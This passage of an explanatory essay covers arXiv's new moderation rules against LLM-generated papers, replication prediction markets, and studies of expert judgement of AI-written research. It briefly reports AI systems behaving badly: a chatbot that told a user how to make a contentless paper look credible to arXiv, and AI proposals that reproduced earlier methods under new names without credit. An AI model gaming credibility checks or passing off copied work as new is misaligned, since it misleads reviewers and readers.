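Brian Josephson, a Nobel laureate in physics, accused arXiv of blacklisting. Critics say it automatically sends papers on subjects such as cold fusion and the paranormal to its general physics category. Ginsparg denied that arXiv targeted particular people but confirmed that its software flagged topics physicists had long considered closed.

Another researcher could not post a paper in the particle theory category until a journal had accepted it. For such authors, arXiv's standard is at least as high as a journal's, although arXiv does not review papers. These cases seem uncommon, and even the outsiders Reyes-Galindo consulted agreed that arXiv works well most of the time.

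### Why the quick look stopped working

Ginsparg has called arXiv's screening "career review" because it mostly checks whether an author belongs to a research community. In *On arXiv, an Influx of AI Slop Pits Surface Against Substance*, Singh (2025) reports Ginsparg's account of how LLMs undermined this screening. Ginsparg's son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, it produced a complete paper with figures and references but no technical content. It also explained how to submit the paper to arXiv and recommended registering with a university email address, which arXiv treated as a sign of credibility.

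Moderators used to skim 10 to 15 abstracts a day and could usually tell when an author didn't know the field. In LLM-written papers, Ginsparg said, the abstract and even individual paragraphs can look reasonable. But large claims in the introduction are missing from the conclusion, and readers notice the gaps in the argument only when they follow it closely. He suspected that good prose might now be a bad sign, as Kusumegi and colleagues found for complex abstracts.

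This makes moderation much slower. Suppose a moderator reads 15 abstracts a day and spends one minute on each. If five of those papers now need 20 minutes each, the work grows from 15 minutes a day to nearly two hours.

Submissions were also increasing. arXiv received 20,569 in September 2024 and about 26,000 a year later. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Smaller servers had the same problem. engrXiv (2025), an engineering archive, reported an increase from about 60 submissions a month to nearly 200, many from "independent researchers" who might not be real people.

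### Four new rules in a year

arXiv responded with four rules that rely less on how a paper reads.

| From | Rule | What arXiv relies on | How an author could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Computer science surveys and position papers need proof of acceptance by a peer-reviewed journal or conference | Somebody else's full review | Find a lenient journal |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an established one; a university email address is no longer enough | A personal connection | Find a careless endorser |
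| May 2026 | Authors face a one-year ban for clear evidence of unchecked LLM output | Mistakes that a careful author would have removed | Check the references |
| October 2026 | Each person can submit two new papers a month and have three active submissions at once | The number of papers, whatever their quality | Have co-authors take turns submitting |

The first rule extends the condition arXiv had set for Sisyphus to all surveys and position papers. The Decoder notes that arXiv never officially accepted either type, so moderators had been posting them at their discretion. An LLM can write a plausible survey without doing any research, so these papers are a sensible place to start. But the rule replaces a quick decision with months of waiting, and a reviewer may judge a position paper mostly by whether they agree with it.

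### Does endorsement favour insiders?

The main advantage of endorsement is that it is difficult to automate. A newcomer can use an LLM to write an abstract but still needs an endorsement from a colleague who knows the work. Ginsparg wanted real endorsements because the endorser could vouch for the paper's reasoning. University email addresses are a poor substitute because former students and hospital staff often have them.

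The rule favours people with contacts, because a capable amateur has to write to strangers when even a weak doctoral student can ask a supervisor. Those strangers face the same decision as a specialist who receives an unsolicited proof, and many will leave the message unread. arXiv has therefore passed part of its triage to people who have even less reason than its moderators to spend time on it.

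Whether the rule also separates good outsiders from bad ones depends on how endorsers behave. Authors who understand their work have an advantage if endorsers ask a technical question before agreeing, but if endorsers approve only people they know, the rule just favors authors with connections. The bias toward acquaintances is older than LLMs: Ginsparg once defined arXiv's community as "our friends and the friends of our friends". The January rule at least applies that bias to newcomers at universities too.

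### Invented references and the one-year ban

LLMs sometimes invent references, and an author who leaves one in a paper has probably not checked it. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, says the threshold for suspension is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation" (CERN Courier, 2026). This includes invented references and comments left in the text by the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. A section chair must confirm each ban, and authors can appeal.

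The Next Web describes research that found at least one fabricated reference in about one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. That is a tenfold rise in about three years, but more than 99.6% of the 2026 papers had none. If arXiv's submissions had the same rate as the 2026 papers, about 146 of the 40,363 it received in September would have contained a fabricated reference.

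An invented reference is a strong cue that an author was careless, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong, since a sound proof can have a bad bibliography. A moderator can infer very little from their absence, because someone with a paper that lacks substance can avoid a ban for invented references by using software to check that every reference exists.

Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted arXiv could enforce it on so many papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Enforcement could also be uneven. If moderators look hardest at unfamiliar authors and papers the software has flagged, they will catch more mistakes there and miss the same invented reference in a well-known professor's paper.

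That is a good reason to check every bibliography automatically, but not to abandon the ban. Sigurðsson, quoted by the blog Economist Writing Every Day, said the ban's main purpose was to stop newcomers and bad actors from "trying repeatedly". It can do that even if arXiv doesn't catch every careless author, as long as those it does catch can't submit again the following week.

### Two papers a month

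Boboris calls the October limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools. Before LLMs, few people could write papers fast enough to need a limit, and moderators dealt with the exceptions individually. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by 404 Media (Gault, 2026) that a fairly small share of authors were now submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. This could delay other authors' papers by days or weeks.

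The limit puts some of the burden on submitters. An author with 20 weak papers has to choose two, while someone who writes one good paper a year is unaffected. By Spence's reasoning, this is the right kind of burden because it falls mainly on the people arXiv wants to discourage.

Avasthi (2026) argues in *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To* that arXiv's monthly submission limit restricts the wrong people, such as a laboratory with three papers ready after two years' work or a student posting thesis chapters. Refused papers count towards the limit, so one moderator's mistake can use up half of an author's monthly allowance. The limit applies only to whoever submits the paper, so the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to share out their submissions among members. Avasthi points out that paper mills can do the same.

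This loophole weakens Avasthi's example of the laboratory, because its members can take turns submitting, but it also makes the rule harder on people who work alone than on groups. Five colleagues can submit ten papers a month between them, while a lone author can submit two. Few people working alone produced more than two sound papers a month in the past, but AI may change that. At two papers a month, one person would need 30 years to post the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October.

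The early figures don't show much effect from the author cap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September. But October is a day longer, and the daily average rose only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360. Submissions had grown by nearly 3% a month over the previous two years, so growth may have slowed slightly, or October may have been an ordinary month. The total also doesn't measure whether the most prolific authors now take up less of moderators' time, which was the purpose of the cap.

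Avasthi would prefer software that checks where a paper's results came from. Authors would attach their data, code and records of what AI tools did, and papers with a complete trail would pass screening quickly. This check would test something closer to the research itself. It suits experiments and computations best, because a program can rerun the statistics on the deposited data. A theoretical argument or a new definition may have no such trail, and an author could use an LLM to invent a data set as well as a bibliography.

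### SocArXiv chooses human judgement

SocArXiv, a much smaller server for the social sciences, instead stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes in *SocArXiv releases AI policy* that the pause was meant to relieve its moderators and give it time to write new rules. The resulting *AI Policy* (2026) allows authors to use LLMs for translation, copy-editing, literature searches and data analysis if they disclose it, but forbids them to use generated text word for word, even if they have checked it. arXiv lets authors use AI tools if they report any significant use and take responsibility for the result.

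SocArXiv's moderators look for a consistent human identity, usually through ORCID, a registry that gives researchers a permanent number. They also have a list of warning signs:

- grand theories with "fanciful equations"
- "proposed frameworks" that barely engage with the theories they combine
- many short sections with bullet points
- long discussions of methods and data without any results

Some of these concern a paper's substance, such as a theory that no evidence could test, which is a problem whoever wrote it. The bullet points are only a matter of style, although Ginsparg has been building detectors for them too. An author can avoid them by asking an LLM to write in long paragraphs, and SocArXiv's policy acknowledges that models may learn its rules and produce papers that comply.

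Cohen's team refuses to enter an "arms race" with such systems or let software make decisions, and it does not promise an "algorithmically pure" policy. Moderators can put a suspicious paper on hold and move on to others that look more human. This saves them time, but an honest author whose writing resembles a chatbot's may wait longer than someone who submits generated text that passes as human. Disclosure can also put honest authors at a disadvantage, because admitting to generated paragraphs reveals a rule violation that moderators might otherwise miss.

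## Can anyone tell which findings will hold up without repeating the work?

Moderators who refuse a preprint seldom learn whether they were right. Replication projects can test this kind of judgement because people's predictions can later be compared with the results. Researchers repeat published experiments with new participants. Before the results come in, other people read the original study and estimate the chance that the repeat will succeed. Success usually means a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. An effect is significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a result at least this strong would appear less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect.

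### Betting on psychology experiments

In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues set up betting markets on 44 studies from three leading psychology journals. Participants, who ranged from graduate students to professors, each received $100 to trade contracts that paid $1 if a study replicated and nothing if it did not. Someone who thinks a study has a 70% chance of replicating expects to profit by buying at 55 cents, so trading moves the price towards a shared estimate. Before trading began, participants gave their own probabilities in a survey. Nobody could bet on a replication they were helping to run.

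Replication teams finished 41 of the studies, and 16 replicated. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right about 29 of the 41, or 71%. The average survey answer was right 58% of the time, and giving more weight to people who rated themselves as experts lowered this to 50%. But 25 of the 41 studies failed to replicate, so someone who predicted failure every time would have been right about 61% of them, four fewer studies than the markets.

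Dreber and colleagues also used the prices to estimate how likely each hypothesis was to be true before anyone tested it. The median was about 9%. Suppose an experiment detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. By the odds rule, a significant result then multiplies the odds by 16, from 9:91 to 144:91, or a 61% chance. The researchers' own median estimate after the original study was 56%. After the replication, it was 98% for findings that replicated and 6% for those that did not.

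### Accuracy against a constant guess

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled these forecasts with those from three later projects. The table adds the score someone would get by giving the same answer for every finding, if they happened to choose the answer that was correct more often.

| Replication project | Findings | Replicated | Best constant guess | Markets right | Surveys right |
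|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals, 2008 | 40 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 54% | 75% | 67% |
| Social science in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 51% | 73% | 66% |

The best result comes from *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues, 2018). Its replications were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect half the size of the original, so fewer of the failures were likely to be due to chance. In experimental economics, by contrast, forecasters did no better than someone who assumed that every finding would replicate.

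An accuracy figure means little without the base rate. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) puts the success rate of replications in social psychology at 25%. Anyone who always bets on failure will therefore be right 75% of the time, better than the markets' pooled score.

The markets were much more reliable when they indicated failure than when they indicated success. Prices indicated failure for 31 findings, and 28 of those failed. Of the other 72, 25 also failed. Traders were too optimistic overall. The average price was 63 cents, but 49% of findings replicated, although some replications in the two earliest projects may have been too small to detect a real effect.

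The latest results are weaker. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes. The correlation for survey forecasts was 0.26, which could easily be chance. The researchers concluded that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting its result.

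### Strength of evidence and surprise

Forecasters could have done about as well by looking only at each finding's original p-value. Gordon and colleagues report that 74% of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. At those rates, a reader who used only this cutoff would have been right about 75 of the 103 findings, as many as the markets. Twardy (2021), who led a later forecasting project, noted that a simple p-value model did nearly as well as the markets but made different predictions. That suggests each contains information the other lacks.

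Other cues are almost as easy to find in a paper. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) report that sample size and effect size help to predict replication. So does whether the claim is a simple effect or an interaction, where one factor matters only in combination with another.

How surprising a finding seems also gives some indication of whether it will hold up, even to people without training. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 people without a psychology PhD whether 27 prominent findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% when the researchers also told them how strong the original evidence was.

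The Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research* quotes Hoogeveen and her colleagues' conclusion that counterintuitive findings are the least likely to replicate. One study that failed to replicate had reported that looking at an image of Rodin's statue *The Thinker* made people less religious, and its lead author later called it "outright silly". The British Psychological Society, which describes this case, objects that many real discoveries also seemed ridiculous at first.

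### SCORE

The largest test so far is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. It began in 2019, involved 865 researchers and drew claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), teams tried to replicate findings from 164 papers and succeeded with 49%. The effects they measured were less than half the size of the originals.

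That 49% depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, applied 13 definitions and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, so the same forecast can be right under one definition and wrong under another.

Two teams made forecasts for about 3,000 of the papers. One used surveys and markets, and the other, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim before estimating how likely it was to replicate. Mody and colleagues, in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, compared both sets of forecasts with the results of 37 replications. Median accuracy was 73% for the markets and surveys and 68% for the discussion groups. If those 37 findings replicated at about the programme's overall rate, making the same guess for every finding would have scored roughly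 50%.

With only 37 outcomes, an observed accuracy of 73% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 60% to the mid-80s. Still, the observed figure almost exactly matches the earlier markets' pooled score. Twardy had thought 80–90% should be possible, partly because the earlier forecasters received no feedback.

### Programs that forecast replication

A program that could predict which findings will replicate as well as people do would cost far less to use. In 2020 Yang Yang, Wu Youyou and Brian Uzzi trained a model on the text of psychology papers that other researchers had already tried to replicate. It was right 65% to 78% of the time on papers outside its training data, about as accurate as prediction markets, and it did better with a paper's words than with its reported statistics.

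Rajtmajer and colleagues report in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* that SCORE's three automated systems, by contrast, could not separate findings that replicated from those that did not. Replication outcomes were scarce, so they had designed the systems to predict experts' assessments, and the systems learned mostly from those.

The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition. Teams received the outcomes of earlier replications for training and had to give each new claim a probability, while the organisers held back the answers. The score, called a Brier score, is the average of

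(probability given − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a successful replication and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time scores exactly 0.25.

| Round | Claims scored | Replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 |

These counts overstate the teams' accuracy because they use each team's best model, chosen after the results were known. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the teams' median accuracy was 63% in the second round, after they had seen the first round's outcomes, compared with 55% for predicting success every time.

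The third round's claims came from a project on health behaviour instead of SCORE. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* shows that the models still ranked claims usefully. Of the fifth of claims they rated highest, 61% replicated, compared with 29% of the fifth they rated lowest. But the models had become overconfident, possibly because the teams had trained them on claims that replicated more often. Moving to unconventional work would be a much bigger change of subject than moving from social science to health behaviour.

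### Forecasting results the model has not seen

Large language models are harder to test because their training data may already include the result of a famous failed replication. The test therefore has to use results that were not in that data.

BrainBench, published in 2024 by Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues, showed models and neuroscientists two versions of a recent abstract, one with its results altered, and asked which was real. The models averaged 81% accuracy and the experts 63%. The researchers looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. But Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, regard this as an easy task, since even a small model can score above 80% with some extra training. BrainBench also counted the published result as the right answer, so a model could score well by knowing what neuroscientists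 usually report, even if many of those findings would not replicate.

In a harder test, Wen and colleagues gave a model descriptions of two AI research ideas, without results, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended, and the model could search only older papers. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs was right 77% of the time.

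On 45 harder pairs about language models, it got 29 right (64.4%). Majority votes among five specialists got 22 right (48.9%), no better than a coin toss. Luck could partly explain the gap.

Models without the special training scored about 50%, which Wen and colleagues call random guessing. But the researchers asked about every pair twice, once in each order, and marked inconsistent answers wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25% under this rule, so the models without the training may have done better than chance.

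The researchers also tested whether the cues that mislead people would mislead the model. When they added the names of famous laboratories to descriptions of the losing ideas, the model's accuracy hardly changed. The model was right about 80% of the time when the more mathematical idea had won and 74% of the time when that idea had lost.

The study's best protection against leaked answers was a set of 33 comparisons from projects that had never been public. The model got 21 right, or 63.6%. But each comparison was between a new idea and an existing method, and new ideas often fail. If the existing method won about two-thirds of the time, a reader who always chose it would have done as well.

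Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) avoided leakage by running new experiments for *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* Models proposed 288 changes to existing machine-learning programs, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Using separate prompts, the researchers asked five models to predict the results. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time. Roughly 43% of the changes helped, so always predicting no improvement would have scored about 57%. No model's predictions favoured the changes it had proposed.

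In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies, mostly randomised trials, whose results appeared only after the models' training data ended. Vivalt gave the models no web access, excluded papers whose findings had leaked early, asked the models to report anything they remembered, and checked that the conclusions held without the most accurately predicted papers. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's average squared error was 39% smaller than the error from predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models also tended to give wider ranges for the effects they predicted badly, so a funder could use these ranges to find the trials most worth running.

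### What carries over to unconventional work

Nearly all the replication forecasts concerned significant results that had already passed peer review, and about half of those results were sound. A favourable forecast would be less useful where successes are rarer. Market prices were above 50 cents for 47 of the 50 findings that replicated (94%) and 25 of the 53 that did not (47%), so a favourable price doubled the odds that a finding would replicate. For the specialist in the earlier example, who receives proofs from strangers and finds one in 1,000 to be right, the same endorsement would raise a proof's chance of being right to 0.2%, still only half the threshold for reading it. An unfavourable price cut the odds about ninefold, but that adds little when a claim is already unlikely to be right.

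Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Suppose 100 surprising claims arrive and five are right. A reader who rejects them all is 95% accurate but misses every discovery. Under the p × V rule, reading all 100 could still be worthwhile if one of the five were valuable enough.

Better forecasting would not fully remove this problem. Bansal and colleagues found that every model underestimated large changes. When a score moved by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. A forecaster with incomplete information should underestimate large changes, because most ideas that look as if they might have a huge effect do not. Although Opus underestimated the biggest successes, its forecasts were slightly too large overall, with real changes averaging about 80% of the predicted size.

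Vivalt asks what economists gain from studies that only modestly change expectations, and suggests that they attempt more ambitious ones. Forecasts are least able to replace experiments in these more ambitious studies.

The cues about evidence probably transfer to unconventional work better than surprise does. A small sample or a p-value just under 0.05 is a reason to doubt any claim. An outsider can fix either by collecting more data, but can't make a surprising result less surprising, even if it is true.

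Dreber and colleagues also suggest running markets on many studies and then replicating a random few. Like MacIver's random checks, this would reveal some false rejections. The method works only for claims that somebody can afford to test. Traders could not bet on a new definition or a philosophical argument, because no experiment would decide who gets paid.

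## How well do experts judge research written by AI?

The forecasters in the replication projects judged studies that people had designed, carried out and written up. When an AI system does some of that work, the features that usually accompany good research may no longer do so. The first large test of this covered only research ideas, the earliest stage of the work.

### Ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet

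In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, each wrote a research proposal on one of seven topics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It looked up related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, then expanded ideas into proposals and ranked them against one another. Si also chose a second set of the model's proposals by hand.

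An LLM then rewrote every proposal in the same style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time, the same as guessing.

Seventy-nine specialists reviewed the proposals without knowing who or what had written them. They rated novelty on a scale from 1 to 10, giving the human proposals an average of 4.84, the AI proposals 5.64 and the hand-picked AI proposals 5.81. The difference remained significant when the researchers averaged the scores by proposal or by reviewer. The AI proposals scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

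The human proposals were probably not their authors' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of an idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The study therefore compared people's ordinary ideas with the ones the model ranked highest out of thousands.

The reviewers also agreed very little. Si and colleagues split them into two groups and used one group's scores to distinguish the other group's top-rated quarter of proposals from its bottom-rated quarter. The method was right 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same measure gave 66% for NeurIPS reviewers in 2021, who were reading finished papers. The proposal reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found a proposal (0.85) and hardly at all with how feasible they thought it was (0.10).

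### What happened when people tried the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out the proposals. Each researcher received a random proposal on a topic they knew and spent about 100 hours on it. People had written 19 of these proposals and the model had written 24. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 specialists reviewed the resulting short papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

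| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The effectiveness scores are the most useful for triage. Experts scoring a proposal forecast how well the method will work, while those scoring a finished project rate how well it worked. On average, the forecasts were right for the human ideas and nearly two points too high for the AI ideas.

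The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. But when each idea was counted once, the human ideas' final lead was not statistically significant. So the study is good evidence that reviewers overrated the AI proposals, but only weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse than the human ones.

Chance may have exaggerated the difference between the two drops. The AI proposals that people carried out had scored 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI proposals in the first study. The human proposals that people carried out had scored 4.8, compared with 5.1 for all the human proposals. Scores that are high or low by luck tend to move back towards the average when somebody rates the same thing again. If the gaps between these scores and the averages were entirely luck, they would explain about 0.75 of the 1.8-point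 difference, leaving about one point.

Before there were results, reviewers often assumed that a proposed method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would deserve publication if the experiments showed significant improvements. Once there were results, reviewers noticed that methods barely beat simple alternatives, cost too much to run or had never been tested against a strong competitor.

Some AI proposals also called for more work than researchers were likely to do. Six called for people to judge the results, but the researchers who carried them out used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. A reviewer of one of these proposals had singled out its planned study with native speakers as a possible major contribution. Removing all six from the analysis did not change the conclusions, so these plans explain only a small part of the drop.

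A model can easily write an ambitious plan, but experienced researchers were better at proposing experiments that fitted into three months, presumably because they had run experiments themselves. A reader who gives credit for ambition will therefore tend to overrate a writer without that experience. Excitement was a particularly bad guide, because the AI proposals that most excited reviewers tended to become less exciting projects.

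Both studies covered only research on new ways of prompting language models, and only one model, from June 2024. Reviewers may no longer need to make such forecasts for ideas that a computer can test. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that can implement hundreds of AI-generated ideas and run the experiments in parallel.

### Experts who went looking for copying

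Reviewers may also have overrated the ideas' novelty. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), 13 experts looked for the papers that 50 AI-written research documents might have come from. Of these documents, 36 were new proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced with Si's published code, four were examples that Si's team had published, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for writing whole papers.

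The experts used a scale from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a direct copy of a method from one or two papers). A 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three papers. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the earlier papers whether they agreed.

The source authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Adding the cases whose source authors could not be reached raises the share to 36%. Only two documents seemed completely original. Copying was at least as common among the 14 documents that developers had chosen to showcase, five of which had confirmed scores of 4 or 5, compared with seven of the 36 new proposals.

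One of Si's published examples, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposed a way to estimate the uncertainty in a language model's answer. Its steps matched those of a 2023 paper one by one, but it used the term "resonance graph" instead of the standard "weighted adjacency matrix". The researchers who wrote the 2023 paper agreed that the method was the same. Si's reviewers had not noticed, although they paid enough attention to novelty to link to earlier papers in 80 of their 298 reviews.

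The instruction to look for copying probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. It may also have led the experts to overestimate copying, and in four cases the source authors lowered the score by two points or more. People also reinvent old methods under new names, and Gupta and Pruthi included no human proposals, so their study can't show whether the model copied more than people do.

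Finding the source of a copied proposal is harder than recognising the copying when given both texts. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the methods of 480 real papers as new proposals. A language model given both the proposal and its source recognised the copying about 89% of the time. When models had to find the source with an academic search engine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 51% of the time and GPT-4o 69%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals it received.

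Specialists also can't reliably tell whether an idea is new. In Peters and Ceci's experiment, editors and reviewers at most of the journals failed to recognise articles their own journal had published. A reader who has ten minutes to decide whether an idea is new relies mostly on memory.

More recent systems still rely heavily on known methods. *Beyond Final Scores* (August 2026) examined 252 solutions that AI agents produced for AI development tasks. In 44% of them, the agent had added several established techniques to a standard approach, and the researchers judged only three solutions novel after checking by hand. However, the tasks rewarded higher scores, so the agents had no particular reason to be original.

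### Ten mathematical results and the papers behind them

A combination of known ideas can still solve an open problem. In August 2026, OpenAI released a paper of nearly 250 pages containing ten mathematical results by its model Astra, then in development. The computing cost about $2,000. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that mathematicians who read the paper closely found that two of the most exciting results drew on important ideas from recent work.

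One result improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces with 1,000 or more dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said that the proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as new. He called this effectively plagiarism and said it "points to research misconduct".

The other result concerns groups, the sets of objects mathematicians use to study symmetry. A group is sofic if simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way, and researchers had long wondered whether every group is sofic. Astra found one that is not. The key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

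Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, made a milder complaint than Miller. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best in the paper to credit earlier ideas, and he blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI had announced that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", which the 2016 and 2019 papers contradicted. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

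OpenAI corrected the announcement. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the results' correctness, met the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper that week.

None of these critics claimed that the theorems were false. A reader who dismissed the soficity paper because its ingredients were old would have missed the answer to a long-standing question, though the proof was less original than the announcement suggested. Journals often judge novelty and correctness together, but this paper does better on correctness than on novelty.

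### A workshop paper and ten unpublished questions

In 2025 Sakana submitted three manuscripts by a newer system, AI Scientist-v2, to a workshop at the ICLR conference. The reviewers didn't know which papers were AI-written. One of the three scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as it had agreed beforehand. The company concluded that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. Another company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted by the main ACL conference that year, although people prepared the manuscript and helped answer the reviewers.

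In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) regard acceptance as weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers that cost little to produce and mention only those accepted. If a weak paper has a 30% chance of getting into a workshop, the chance that at least one gets in is 66% with three submissions and 97% with ten. Sakana's result is easier to interpret than most because the company said how many papers it had submitted.

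*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) is a test made up of ten questions from the mathematicians' own research. They had already solved the questions when they published them in February 2026, but they kept the solutions off the internet until releasing them about a week later.

OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at all ten questions and at first thought six were probably right. After reading the official solutions and other mathematicians' comments, it decided one of the six was wrong. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia also attempted the questions. Most of the specialists who checked its work judged six answers correct, but they disagreed about one of the six. In both cases, people who knew the subject studied a short proof and still could not settle at once whether it was correct.

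The organisers made the next round more formal. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports that from March to June 2026 they tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems built by university teams. According to *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), expert referees judged the solutions on correctness and quality of explanation. Marking the two separately makes it harder for a failed proof to get credit because it is well written.

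### Two papers that the original authors rejected

Kirgis and colleagues wanted judges who knew a question better than ordinary reviewers do, so they found two teams that had submitted papers to the NeurIPS 2026 conference but had not yet made them public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tables receives data unlike its training data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each team's question. A member of each team then graded the result as a conference paper.

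The agents' papers received a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had relied on hand-picked examples or artificial data. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

Other parts of the work impressed both graders. They praised the literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early ideas. The agents had also run hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem themselves. They went wrong later, when an early test failed and they usually gave up the idea instead of designing a better test. AI reviewing tools found many of the same faults as the human graders, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

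The finished papers were not well written, even though the agents had revised them once because the researchers found the first versions incomprehensible. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, called it "dense and heavily hedged". Both papers ran over the page limit, so NeurIPS would have desk-rejected them anyway. They also had fewer references than the teams' own papers (16 versus 52, and 36 versus 69). An editor who skimmed these papers would have been right to reject them, but partly for flaws that the next author could fix with one more instruction to the model.

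Before the experiment, twelve of the study's collaborators predicted how it would go. Their median estimate was that a paper had a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, so rejection did not surprise them. But they were often wrong about how the agents would fail. Nine of the 11 who answered expected endless technical errors, and seven expected the agents to cherry-pick results. The agents overcame the technical errors, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Instead, the agents abandoned exciting claims and reported negative results.

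The study covered only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, which might have made them less open to a different approach. The study did not compare the AI with human researchers given the same six days. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they had publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself without human help. A second run of the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems, so the problems were not specific to one model.

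### Reruns that did not make it into the write-up

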